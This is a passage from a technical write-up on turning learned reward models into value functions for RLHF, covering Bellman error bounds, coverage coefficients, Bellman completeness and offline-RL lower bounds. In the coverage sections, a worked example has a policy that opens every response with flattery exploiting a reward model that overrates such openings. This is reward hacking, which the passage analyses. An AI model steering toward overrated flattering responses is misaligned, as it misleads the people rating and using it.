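where $v$ ranges over the possible next tokens. If the condition holds exactly, one can work backwards from the end of the response to show that $U$ is the highest score of any completion. This is the optimal value $V^*$ for the reward model's scores, and the condition is the optimal form of the Bellman equation with a terminal reward and no discount.

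In the two-token example, the best-case value is higher for a as the first token, while the data policy's mean value is higher for b. The best-case value is appropriate if the search can choose the rest of the response well, and the mean is appropriate if the data policy will generate the rest.

The best-case value is also more sensitive than the mean to errors in the reward model. Suppose a prefix has 1,000 equally likely completions and the reward model overrates one of them by 2 points. The mean rises by 0.002, but the maximum can rise by the full 2 points. A search that follows the maximum would then produce the overrated response.

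The mean value is also easier to learn from stored responses, because the score of one response sampled from the data policy is an unbiased estimate of the mean value of each of its prefixes but only a lower bound on the best-case value.

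## Solving the Bellman equation with a learned reward

One can solve the Bellman equation with a reward model $R$ in place of the true reward $r$, as in the appendix by Huang and colleagues, instead of using the model's scores for prefixes as values. The solution, $Q_R$, can be wrong because $R$ can score finished responses inaccurately. A practical method adds a second error because it solves the equation only approximately.

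The bounds below assume that both errors have a known maximum over everything the policy could write. The paper's lemma makes a weaker assumption, bounding the reward model's error only on the preference data. The section on stored data deals with this gap.

### The exact solution

For a fixed policy the Bellman equation is linear, so one can write it with a matrix. Let $P^\pi$ have a row and a column for every pair of a prefix and a next token. The row for $(s,a)$ contains the probability $\pi(a' \mid s')$ of each pair $(s',a')$ that can come next, where $s'$ is the next prefix. The equation and its solution are

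$$Q_R = R + \gamma P^\pi Q_R, \qquad Q_R = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} R = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k (P^\pi)^k R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term with index $k$ is the discounted reward that the policy can expect $k$ tokens later.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this inverse for general decision processes, where it exists for any $\gamma$ below 1. For text it also exists at $\gamma = 1$. Each multiplication by $P^\pi$ moves one token further into the response, and no response has more than $H$ tokens, so $(P^\pi)^H = 0$ and the sum has at most $H$ terms.

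### Error from the reward model

The true action-value $Q^\pi$ solves the same equation with $r$ in place of $R$. Subtracting one solution from the other gives

$$Q_R - Q^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}(R - r).$$

The error in the value is therefore the value that the policy would have if its reward were $R - r$. Each row of $P^\pi$ sums to at most 1, so if $|R - r| \le \varepsilon_R$ everywhere, then

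$$|Q_R - Q^\pi| \le \varepsilon_R\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the standard discounted bound and the obvious candidate for the $\varepsilon_{R2Q}$ that Huang and colleagues leave unspecified. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows the value error to be up to 100 times the reward model's error. At $\gamma = 1$, the setting they use to train their value model, the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee.

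The limit on length gives a usable bound. If the reward model scores every token and can be wrong by $\varepsilon_R$ each time, the sum has at most $H$ terms and the error at $\gamma = 1$ is at most $H\varepsilon_R$. With a terminal reward, $R - r$ is zero everywhere except at the last token, which each response reaches once. The error for a prefix is then

$$V_R(s_t) - V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T-t}\,\big(R(x,y) - r(x,y)\big) \mid s_t\big],$$

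and it cannot exceed $\varepsilon_R$, however long the response is. The per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model does not change this, because RLHF code computes the penalty exactly from the two models' probabilities.

At $\gamma = 1$, the value error is the reward model's average error over the policy's completions, so errors of opposite sign cancel. The table shows this in the two-token example for two reward models that are each wrong by 0.1 on every response.

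| | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| ba | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| bb | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of prefix a under the data policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value of prefix b under the data policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Model 1 gives both prefixes their correct values because its errors cancel. Model 2's errors all have the same sign after each first token, so both values are wrong by the full 0.1.

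The cancellation depends on the policy. If the policy generates a as its second token with probability 0.9, Model 1's value for prefix a is 0.82, while the true value is 0.9. The errors also don't cancel at the last token, where Model 1 gives ba and bb the same score, so its scores can't be used to pick the better one.

Policy training uses advantages, and the size of the value error can be a poor guide to the error in these. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by $\varepsilon_R$, every value is wrong by the maximum amount, but every advantage is correct at $\gamma = 1$. The advantage error is largest when the reward model's error is $+\varepsilon_R$ after one token and $-\varepsilon_R$ after all the alternatives, which changes that token's advantage by $2(1-\pi(a \mid s))\,\varepsilon_R$. Model 2 has this pattern, and under the data policy it gives the first token $a$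 an advantage of −0.25 instead of −0.15.

### Error from an imperfect solver

No one can invert a matrix with a row for every possible prefix and token, so in practice a network $\hat Q$ approximates the solution. Its Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation,

$$\hat Q - \big(R + \gamma P^\pi \hat Q\big).$$

Let $\delta$ be the largest absolute residual. Jiang and Xie give the classical result that $\hat Q$ is then within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the exact solution. The derivation is the same as before, with the residual in the place of $R - r$. Adding the two errors gives

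$$|\hat Q - Q^\pi| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a terminal reward and no discount, this becomes

$$|\hat Q - Q^\pi| \le \varepsilon_R + H\delta.$$

The length of the response multiplies only the solver's error, because the reward model scores a response once while the solver can make an error at every token.

| Setting | Error from the reward model | Error from the solver |
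|---|---|---|
| $\gamma < 1$, reward at every token | $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ | $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ |
| $\gamma = 1$, reward at every token | $H\varepsilon_R$ | $H\delta$ |
| $\gamma = 1$, terminal reward | $\varepsilon_R$ | $H\delta$ |

In the two-token example, suppose that the reward model is perfect but each estimate is 0.05 higher than the right-hand side of its equation. The action-values of the last tokens are then 0.05 too high. The estimate for a first token a includes this error plus another 0.05, so it is 0.6 instead of 0.5. At 1,024 tokens, the maximum length Huang and colleagues train on, a residual of 0.001 at every token could add up to an error of about 1.

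This is the worst case. Jiang and Xie also show that the error in a policy's estimated return equals the expected sum of the signed residuals along its path. Residuals largely cancel if they are as often positive as negative, but a small systematic bias adds to the error with every token.

A low training loss does not guarantee a small $\delta$, because the loss averages over tokens. Suppose all responses have 1,000 tokens and a reward of 1, and a value model assigns 0 to every prefix and next token. The residual is zero at 999 tokens and −1 at the last, so the mean squared residual is only 0.001 even though every value is wrong by 1.

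### Averaging final scores

The simplest method is to regress on the final score, as outcome-supervised value models do. The targets contain no value predictions, so errors cannot pass from one token to the next, and the error bound has only ordinary regression error, with no factor of $H$.

However, the targets are noisy because a single response may be much better or worse than the average completion of its prefix. Estimating the value of a policy other than the data policy also requires weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the data policy, and these weights can become extreme for long responses.

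### Temporal-difference learning

DVPO uses temporal-difference targets, which are less noisy because the value model's prediction for the next token averages over many possible endings, but they also let errors spread. At first, only the targets at the last token contain information about the reward. Training has to pass this information back one token at a time, although a neural network can speed this up by generalising between similar prefixes.

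For a policy $\pi$ other than the data policy, the target has to average over $\pi$'s next tokens instead of using the stored one:

$$R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,\bar Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the constant copy of the value model. If the value model outputs a number for every token in the vocabulary, one can calculate this sum exactly without generating any text.

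Many implementations mix the two kinds of target using a parameter $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 0$ relies on the prediction one token ahead and $\lambda = 1$ on the full return of the stored response. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested $\lambda$ with Gemma 7B in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 64.5 to 60.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 24.9 to 22.6 per cent on MATH, a harder set of problems. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the target relies on a prediction only about 20 tokens ahead on average, so prediction errors have many chances to build up. The drop is consistent with the $H\delta$ term, but the evidence is indirect because $\lambda$ also changed the loss that trained the policy.

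### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation turns the same idea into a series of separate regressions:

1. Start with an estimate $f_0$ that is zero everywhere.
2. Use the current estimate $f_{k-1}$ to compute the target $R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, f_{k-1}(s',a')$ for every stored token.
3. Fit a new function $f_k$ to these fixed targets by least squares.
4. Repeat the last two steps. For text, $H$ rounds are enough if every fit is exact.

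The fits are rarely exact, and the method can fail even when they have every apparent advantage. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which it diverges despite unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a function class that contains the correct answer. The class must also contain the target of every intermediate round. This condition, called Bellman completeness, requires that putting any function in the class into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also in the class. A larger network does not necessarily help, because each function added to the class creates a new target that the class must also contain.

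For text with a terminal reward and no discount, the exact target after $k$ rounds is the expected reward from completions that end within $k$ tokens. The network therefore has to predict how soon the policy will stop writing, even though the final value may depend very little on when it stops.

One can also fit a separate function for each position, starting from the last and working backwards, as Jamieson's *Lecture 12* describes for a finite horizon. This takes exactly $H$ regressions, so errors cannot keep growing indefinitely. But if a target lies outside the function class, the bias still accumulates over the $H$ stages.

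### Residual minimisation

A more direct approach is to treat the squared Bellman residual as an ordinary loss and minimise it, adjusting the predictions on both sides of the equation at once. There is then a single loss to minimise and no sequence of changing targets. In most environments, however, one cannot measure this loss correctly from stored data. If $Y$ is the right-hand side computed from one randomly sampled next state, then

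$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - Y)^2\big] = \big(\hat Q - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The first term is the squared residual to minimise. The second would be harmless if it were constant, but $Y$ contains the value model's own predictions, so training can lower the loss by making the values of different next states more alike, even when they should differ. An unbiased estimate of the first term needs two independent samples of the next state, but a stored dataset usually has only one. This is called the "double-sampling problem".

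The two-token example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model assigns one value to the prompt and one to each prefix, and we fit these values by minimising the squared differences between successive values and between the last value and the reward. With many responses from the data policy, the minimum is at 0.575 for prefix a and 0.725 for prefix b. The correct values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the method halves the difference between the two prefixes.

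For text, the next prefix is known, so the only randomness in $Y$ is the choice of the token after it. Averaging over this choice exactly, using the policy's probabilities, makes $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ zero. In the example, this gives 0.5 and 0.8.

Knowing the transitions does not remove the bias if the loss still uses only the single next token in the stored response. The bias also arises when the next state depends on something other than the language model, such as a user's reply or a search engine's results. Temporal-difference learning avoids the bias in both cases by treating the target as constant, but it then no longer minimises a single fixed loss.

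### Optimal and KL-regularised values

The bounds for a terminal reward also hold for the other two forms of the Bellman equation. If two lists of numbers differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$ in each position, their maxima differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. The same is true of the logarithmic average in the KL-regularised form. The exact solutions under the learned reward are therefore within $\varepsilon_R$ of those under the true reward, and an imperfect solver again adds at most $H\delta$ to the error.

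Jamieson's lecture notes prove a related result for a policy that always chooses the token with the highest estimated value. Its expected reward is below the optimum by at most twice the sum of the largest residuals at each step. Adding the reward model's error gives a maximum loss of $2(\varepsilon_R + H\delta)$. In the two-token example, an exact solver with Model 2 would choose ba because it scores 1.0, and would lose 0.1 compared with aa.

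The error bounds are the same for a maximum as for a mean, but typical errors are larger with a maximum because a single overrated option can raise it. Suppose that ten completions are equally good and the reward model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by 0.1, independently. The error in their mean score is zero on average, but the highest score is 0.1 too high unless the model underrates all ten, which has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A solver that takes a maximum at every token favours overrated options each time, so the errors tend to add up instead of cancelling.

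The KL-regularised value is between the mean and the maximum. With a terminal reward and no discount, its exact solution is

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big) \mid s\big].$$

If a prefix has many equally good completions and the reward model overrates half of them by 0.1 and underrates the rest by 0.1, this value is too high by 0.005 at $\beta = 1$ and by 0.043 at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the error approaches 0.1.

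The formula also shows that a fixed reward model determines $V_\beta$ once the reference policy and $\beta$ are fixed. None of these changes during training, so a value function for the regularised optimum can stay fixed while the policy trains, unlike the value of the current policy.

### Three methods for language models

Three recent methods solve the KL-regularised equation for language models. They use the fact that the optimal policy and its action-values determine each other once the value of the prefix is known:

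$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The language model can therefore represent $Q$ through its own token probabilities.

The method of Ji and colleagues, direct Q-function optimization (DQO), trains the language model together with a separate value network $V_\phi$. In its one-step form, both minimise the squared residual

$$\Big(V_\phi(s_t) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - r_t - V_\phi(s_{t+1})\Big)^2.$$

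DQO learns from stored responses, giving each a capped weight based on how likely the current policy is to produce it. Removing the weights from the policy's loss lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5 to below 59 per cent. The weighted version slightly outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from stored comparisons, which reached 63.5 per cent.

ShiQ, by Clavier and colleagues, uses the language model's logits, the raw scores from which the model computes token probabilities, as action-values, so it needs no separate value network. A naive Q-learning update does not work well on logits, so Clavier and colleagues derive modified losses from the Bellman equations. Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix changes the value but not the probabilities, which is one difficulty for any such method.

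Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), also use the logits, but they add up the residuals over the whole response before squaring. With a terminal reward, the intermediate values cancel. Apart from a constant factor, this leaves

$$\Big(V_\theta(x) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - R(x,y)\Big)^2.$$

TBRM thus directly controls the sum of the residuals, which determines the error in a policy's estimated return. A method that only makes each residual small has to allow for up to $H$ of them adding up. However, TBRM's loss does not fix the overall level of the logits after the first token, so one cannot read the values of later prefixes from them. One can still calculate each value as the prompt's value plus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the prefix.

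Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks. With four responses per prompt, TBRM's average accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With one response per prompt, it was about one point higher than PPO's, although PPO did better on the 2024 AIME competition problems (25.4 against 24.1 per cent).

These results show that solving a Bellman equation can work for language models of this size. They provide less evidence about converting a learned reward, because the rewards for TBRM and DQO came from checking final answers and so had little or no $\varepsilon_R$. TBRM also generated new responses throughout training, so its experiments did not test learning from a fixed dataset.

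### The free constant in pairwise reward models

The discount also determines whether the free zero point of a pairwise reward model matters. If one adds a constant $c(x)$ to every final score for a prompt $x$, the value of a prefix changes by

$$c(x)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T-t} \mid s_t\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$, this is $c(x)$ everywhere and cancels in the advantages. Below 1, the advantage changes by

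$$c(x)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T-t} \mid s_t,a_t\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T-t} \mid s_t\big]\Big).$$

This is zero if all completions have the same length, but it is usually nonzero if the choice of token affects the length of the response.

For example, suppose that the policy is equally likely to end its response now or to write 100 more tokens, and both responses have a score of 0, so neither choice has an advantage. Someone could add 5 to both scores, which doesn't change the pairwise loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shorter response would then be worth 5 and the longer one about 1.8, so stopping would have an advantage of about +1.6. Subtracting 5 instead would give it an advantage of about −1.6. An arbitrary choice of zero point can therefore train the policy to write shorter or longer responses.

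Van der Laan and colleagues state a general rule for changing rewards without changing the optimal policy in KL-regularised problems of this kind. Under this rule, adding $c(x)$ to the reward at the last token requires also adding $(1-\gamma)\,c(x)$ at every earlier token. At $\gamma = 1$ the second amount is zero, so shifting only the final score leaves the policy unchanged. With a lower discount, developers have to choose the reward model's zero point deliberately, even if the model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

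## What the stored data must cover

The error bounds for the conversion assume that the reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon_R$ on anything the policy could write. No training method guarantees this. Training makes the reward model's average error small on responses like those in its data, and a test on held-out responses measures the same average. A response that almost never occurs in the data barely affects this average, however wrong its score is.

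Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the responses in the reward model's training data. The model's root-mean-square error on those responses is

$$\bar\varepsilon_R = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(R(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\big]}.$$

The error in the value of another policy $\pi$ depends on how wrong the scores are for the responses $\pi$ writes. A bound must therefore account for how much more often $\pi$ writes a response than $\mu$ does.

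### Coverage coefficients

For whole responses, the coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two probabilities,

$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

$C$ equals 1 when the policies are the same and is infinite when $\pi$ can generate a response that $\mu$ never generates. This can easily happen because many samplers discard unlikely tokens, which gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. In the two-token example, a policy that picks a as its second token with probability 0.9 generates aa 45 per cent of the time, while the coin-tossing data policy generates it 25 per cent of the time, so $C = 0.45/0.25 = 1.8$.

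Work on offline reinforcement learning more often uses a coefficient for state-action pairs,

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_t \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{d^\mu_t(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. This can be far smaller. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the data policy tosses a coin and the policy of interest always takes the same action. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence is $2^H$, which exceeds $10^{30}$ at 100 steps.

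Text lacks this advantage because a prefix contains every earlier token, and the last prefix plus the last token is the complete response. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) point out in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the two coefficients are essentially equal for a language model that writes token by token.

### From error on the data to error in the value

For any function $\xi$ of the response,

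$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\xi^2] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, \xi(y)^2 \le C\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[\xi^2].$$

With $\xi = R - r$, this translates the reward model's error on the data into its error on the policy's own responses. For a terminal reward without discounting, the error in the prompt's value is the mean of $R - r$ over those responses. A mean is never larger than the root-mean-square, so

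$$|V_R(x) - V^\pi(x)| \le \sqrt{C}\;\bar\varepsilon_R.$$

The right-hand side also bounds the root-mean-square value error over the prefixes that $\pi$ reaches at any given step. The error at a prefix is the average error of its completions, and averaging cannot raise a mean square.

The bound can hold with equality. Suppose that 1 per cent of the data policy's responses open with flattery, and that the reward model overrates these by 0.5 and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error is 0.05. A policy that always opens with flattery but otherwise writes like the data policy has $C = 100$, and its converted value is too high by 0.5, which is exactly $\sqrt{100} \times 0.05$.

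Ratios multiply over tokens, so $C$ can grow very quickly with length. If $\pi$ gives each token of some 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, the ratio for the response is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. With the same error of 0.05, the bound is about 5.9, which is uninformative if rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1, since the error then cannot exceed 1. A bound below 1 requires $C$ to be below 400, which allows a ratio of about 1.06 per token at 100 tokens and 1.006 at 1,024 tokens. Jiang and Xie note that the product stays moderate if the per-token ratio exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/H$, but only policies very close to the data policy meet this condition.

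The requirement is weaker near the end of a response. For a prefix from the data with ten tokens left to write, only those ten ratios count, and $1.1^{10}$ is about 2.6.

### Using the average ratio instead of the largest

The largest ratio may belong to a response that $\pi$ almost never writes. One can avoid depending on it by writing the value error as $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(\pi/\mu)(R - r)]$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

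$$|V_R(x) - V^\pi(x)| \le \sqrt{C_2}\;\bar\varepsilon_R, \qquad C_2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\pi/\mu)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\pi/\mu\big].$$

$C_2$ is the average ratio over the policy's own responses, so it never exceeds $C$.

$C_2$ can be far smaller than $C$. Suppose each token is a choice between two options, which $\mu$ picks with equal probability and $\pi$ picks with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The largest ratio per token is 1.1, so $C$ is again about 13,800 at 100 tokens. But each token multiplies $C_2$ by only $\tfrac12(1.1^2 + 0.9^2) = 1.01$, so $C_2$ is about 2.7 and the bound falls from 5.9 to 0.08. $C_2$ still grows exponentially, though, and at 1,024 tokens it is about 27,000, which gives a bound of 8.2.

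The average ratio doesn't help when the policy concentrates on a small part of the data. The flattering policy produces only responses that it favours by a factor of 100, so $C_2$ is also 100. This is the more worrying case for RLHF, since training deliberately concentrates the policy on high-scoring responses. The $C_2$ bound also applies only to the average error at the prompt. Jiang and Xie caution that this kind of coverage can guarantee an accurate estimate of the policy's return without guaranteeing accurate values at individual states.

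Both coefficients ignore generalisation. A reward model can score an unfamiliar response correctly because it resembles familiar ones, and Jiang and Xie describe a coefficient that allows for this in linear models. They apply it to Bellman residuals, but the same algebra works for the reward error. If $R - r$ is a linear function of some features $\phi(x,y)$, then one can replace $C$ with

$$C_\phi = \max_{u} \frac{u^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi\phi^\top]\, u}{u^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]\, u}.$$

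$C_\phi$ can be finite even when $\pi$ writes responses that never occur in the data, provided the data vary in every feature direction those responses use. But it is hard to know whether the error is linear in features that the data cover well. If the feature is a flattering opening, which only 1 per cent of the responses in the data have, $C_\phi$ is also 100.

### Covering one policy or all of them

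The data need to cover only the policy being evaluated, a condition researchers call single-policy coverage. If the critic has to work for every policy in a class $\Pi$, the largest coefficient over the class, $\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C(\pi,\mu)$, must be small. This condition is called all-policy coverage.

All-policy coverage is impractical for text without further restrictions. Jiang and Xie show that in a tree where every sequence of actions leads to a different end, the all-policy coefficient is at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ for any dataset, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This is because, with $N$ possible responses, the data policy must give at least one of them probability $1/N$ or less, and a policy that always writes that response has a coefficient of at least $N$. In the two-token example, $N = 4$ and the coin-tossing policy achieves the minimum coefficient of 4. With a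 vocabulary of 50,000 and responses of 100 tokens, $N$ is about $10^{470}$.

The coverage requirement also applies to the "global" value model that Huang and colleagues propose as a critic for many policies. Mixing responses from several policies covers each of them (an equal mixture of $k$ policies has a coverage coefficient of at most $k$ for each), but no mixture can cover everything that later training might produce. Any guarantee for later policies has to come from generalisation or from keeping the policy near the data.

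### Realizability and completeness

The reward model's error is fixed before the solver starts, so coverage is enough to bound its effect. The solver then makes errors of its own. Let $\bar\delta$ be the largest root-mean-square Bellman residual at any position in the stored responses. Translating the residuals in the same way as the reward error gives, for a terminal reward and no discount,

$$|\hat V(x) - V^\pi(x)| \le \sqrt{C}\,\big(\bar\varepsilon_R + H\bar\delta\big),$$

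if the solver's data also come from $\mu$. This is the average-error counterpart of the worst-case bound $\varepsilon_R + H\delta$. It is useful only if training can make $\bar\delta$ small, which depends on the functions that the value model can represent as well as on the data.

In ordinary regression, it is enough for the function class $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the target. Here that condition is $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$, and researchers call it realizability. Fitted Q evaluation also needs Bellman completeness, which in this notation is

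$$\mathcal{T}^\pi f \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $f$ in place of $Q$.

A model with one weight shows what can go wrong. Suppose that every response has two tokens and a reward of 0, and that the model predicts $w$ at the first token and $2w$ at the second. The correct weight is 0, so realizability holds. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the stored tokens are first tokens, perhaps because most of the stored responses broke off early. In each round, the target is $2w$ at the first token and 0 at the second, and the new weight $w'$ minimises

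$$0.9\,(w' - 2w)^2 + 0.1\,(2w' - 0)^2.$$

The solution is $w' \approx 1.38\,w$. Starting from 1, the weight reaches about 26 after ten rounds, although the data contain both tokens and the minimisation is exact. More data in the same proportions would not help. The model's predictions have the form $w'$ and $2w'$, so they cannot match the targets $2w$ and 0 at once, and the first tokens have the most influence on the fit because they are more frequent. With equal numbers of first and second tokens, the weight would shrink by 60 per cent each round.

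### The linear case

Completeness usually holds only approximately. The inherent Bellman error measures how badly a function class violates it:

$$\eta = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(g - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

Even with a separate regression for each position, the value error can include a term of $H\sqrt{C}\,\eta$ that no amount of data removes.

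If the function class consists of linear functions of some features, $\eta$ is zero when the rewards and transition probabilities are also linear in those features. Jiang and Xie use such "linear" decision processes as a standard example of completeness. To be a linear process, text would need as many features as there are pairs of a prefix and a next token, because each pair leads to a different new prefix and the matrix of transition probabilities therefore has full rank. Completeness might still hold for some smaller set of features, but the structure of text doesn't guarantee it.

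Linear models do have a method that needs only realizability. Instead of repeating the regression, least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTDQ) solves directly for the weights $\theta$ at which it would stop changing:

$$A\theta = b, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',\pi)\big)^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,R(s,a)\big],$$

where $\phi(s',\pi)$ is the average feature vector over the policy's next tokens. In the one-weight example, $A = -0.5$ and $b = 0$, so LSTDQ returns the correct weight of 0 where the repeated regression diverges. But if first tokens made up 80 per cent of the data, $A$ would be zero and the equation would have no unique solution.

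With a learned reward, the weights are wrong by $A^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\,(R-r)]$. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the size of this error is at most the root-mean-square reward error over the stored tokens divided by the smallest singular value of $A$. That singular value therefore serves as a coverage coefficient, but it is a poor measure of coverage. Jiang and Xie note that it changes when the features are rescaled, falls to zero if a feature is redundant, and has no clear interpretation when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

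### What no algorithm can do

Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that coverage and realizability without completeness are not enough for efficient learning from stored data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

In their construction, an agent makes one choice that matters, between a safe option and a gamble. Leaving discounting aside, the safe option pays 3/8. The gamble leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, from which the agent gets a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The data also contain decoy states, which the gamble never reaches. These lead either to a reward of 0 or to a final state Z, whose reward the data do not show. There are two possible worlds:

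| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a reward of 1 from the hidden group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better choice | Safe option | Gamble |
| Share of stored transitions that lead to a reward of 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that lead to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The overall frequencies are identical, so the learner can tell the worlds apart only by seeing the same intermediate states repeatedly. The number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large. This holds even though the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy and the class contains only two value functions, one of which is correct. The result extends to evaluating a single fixed policy and to linear models with two features.

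Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data that actual policies generate, because one could object that real data would not contain states that no policy can reach. In this setting, the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

The constructions rely on random transitions. Foster and colleagues observe that if transitions are deterministic, as they are in text, coverage and realizability are sufficient, because minimising the Bellman residual avoids the double-sampling problem. This helps less than it seems for text, because their coverage condition applies to all policies, which makes the coefficient at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H$. The lower bounds also become relevant again when a language model interacts with users or external tools, whose replies it cannot predict.

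Under partial coverage, the data cover the optimal policy but not the alternatives. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that learning is then not efficient, even if the function class contains $Q^*$ and is Bellman complete.

In their example, the agent's first action leads to one of two large groups of states, and the optimal value is 1 in both. From the good group, the agent gets the reward by taking an action that the data contain. From the bad group, it has to take one of two other actions, neither of which appears in the data. The learner has only four candidate value functions to consider, and it still may not know which first action is safe. The direct clue is a small difference $\Delta$ between the average immediate rewards of the two first actions. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum,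 the learner needs a number of samples proportional to at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|},\; \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values should be treated as a separate problem from choosing a policy that is safe under every estimate consistent with the data. The choice becomes manageable if the best action is clearly better than the next best, or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy, as RLHF's KL penalty does. For objectives with such a penalty, they show that the required number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in the best earlier result, provided the values can be estimated from the data.

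### Sampling new completions

Much of this difficulty comes from inferring transitions and returns from a fixed dataset, which developers of language models don't have to do. They know the transitions, have the policy, and can score any number of new responses with the fixed reward model. They can therefore estimate $V_R$ at a prefix by sampling completions from $\pi$ and averaging their scores, as VinePPO does. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error with 100 completions is at most 0.05. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the response or its resemblance to the stored data, and it requires neither completeness nor realizability.

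Sampling thus removes the term $H\sqrt{C}\,\bar\delta$ from the bound, but $\sqrt{C}\,\bar\varepsilon_R$ remains. The estimate converges on $V_R$, the policy's value according to the reward model. In the flattery example, a million completions would give a very precise estimate of a value that is too high by 0.5. To correct this error, someone would have to judge responses from the new policy, but Huang and colleagues assume that there are no new judgements.

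The value model and the reward model therefore rely on two datasets with different requirements. A value model can train on responses that nobody has rated, and developers can generate more of them whenever the policy changes. The reward model's coverage depends on the responses that raters compared, which stay the same. Huang and colleagues' lemma assumes that the reward model is accurate on the preference data, but this does not limit its error on other responses unless one adds a bound on $C$ or an assumption about generalisation.

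### Labels for whole responses only

Labels for every step might seem to reduce the coverage problem. When a model is trained only on totals, its errors on individual steps can cancel out and go undetected, but the same errors might add up under another policy.

Jia and colleagues show that this is less of a problem than it appears. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error of a learned reward at one step, with values between −1 and 1, and let $f(\tau)$ be the total over a sequence $\tau$. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, up to a constant factor,

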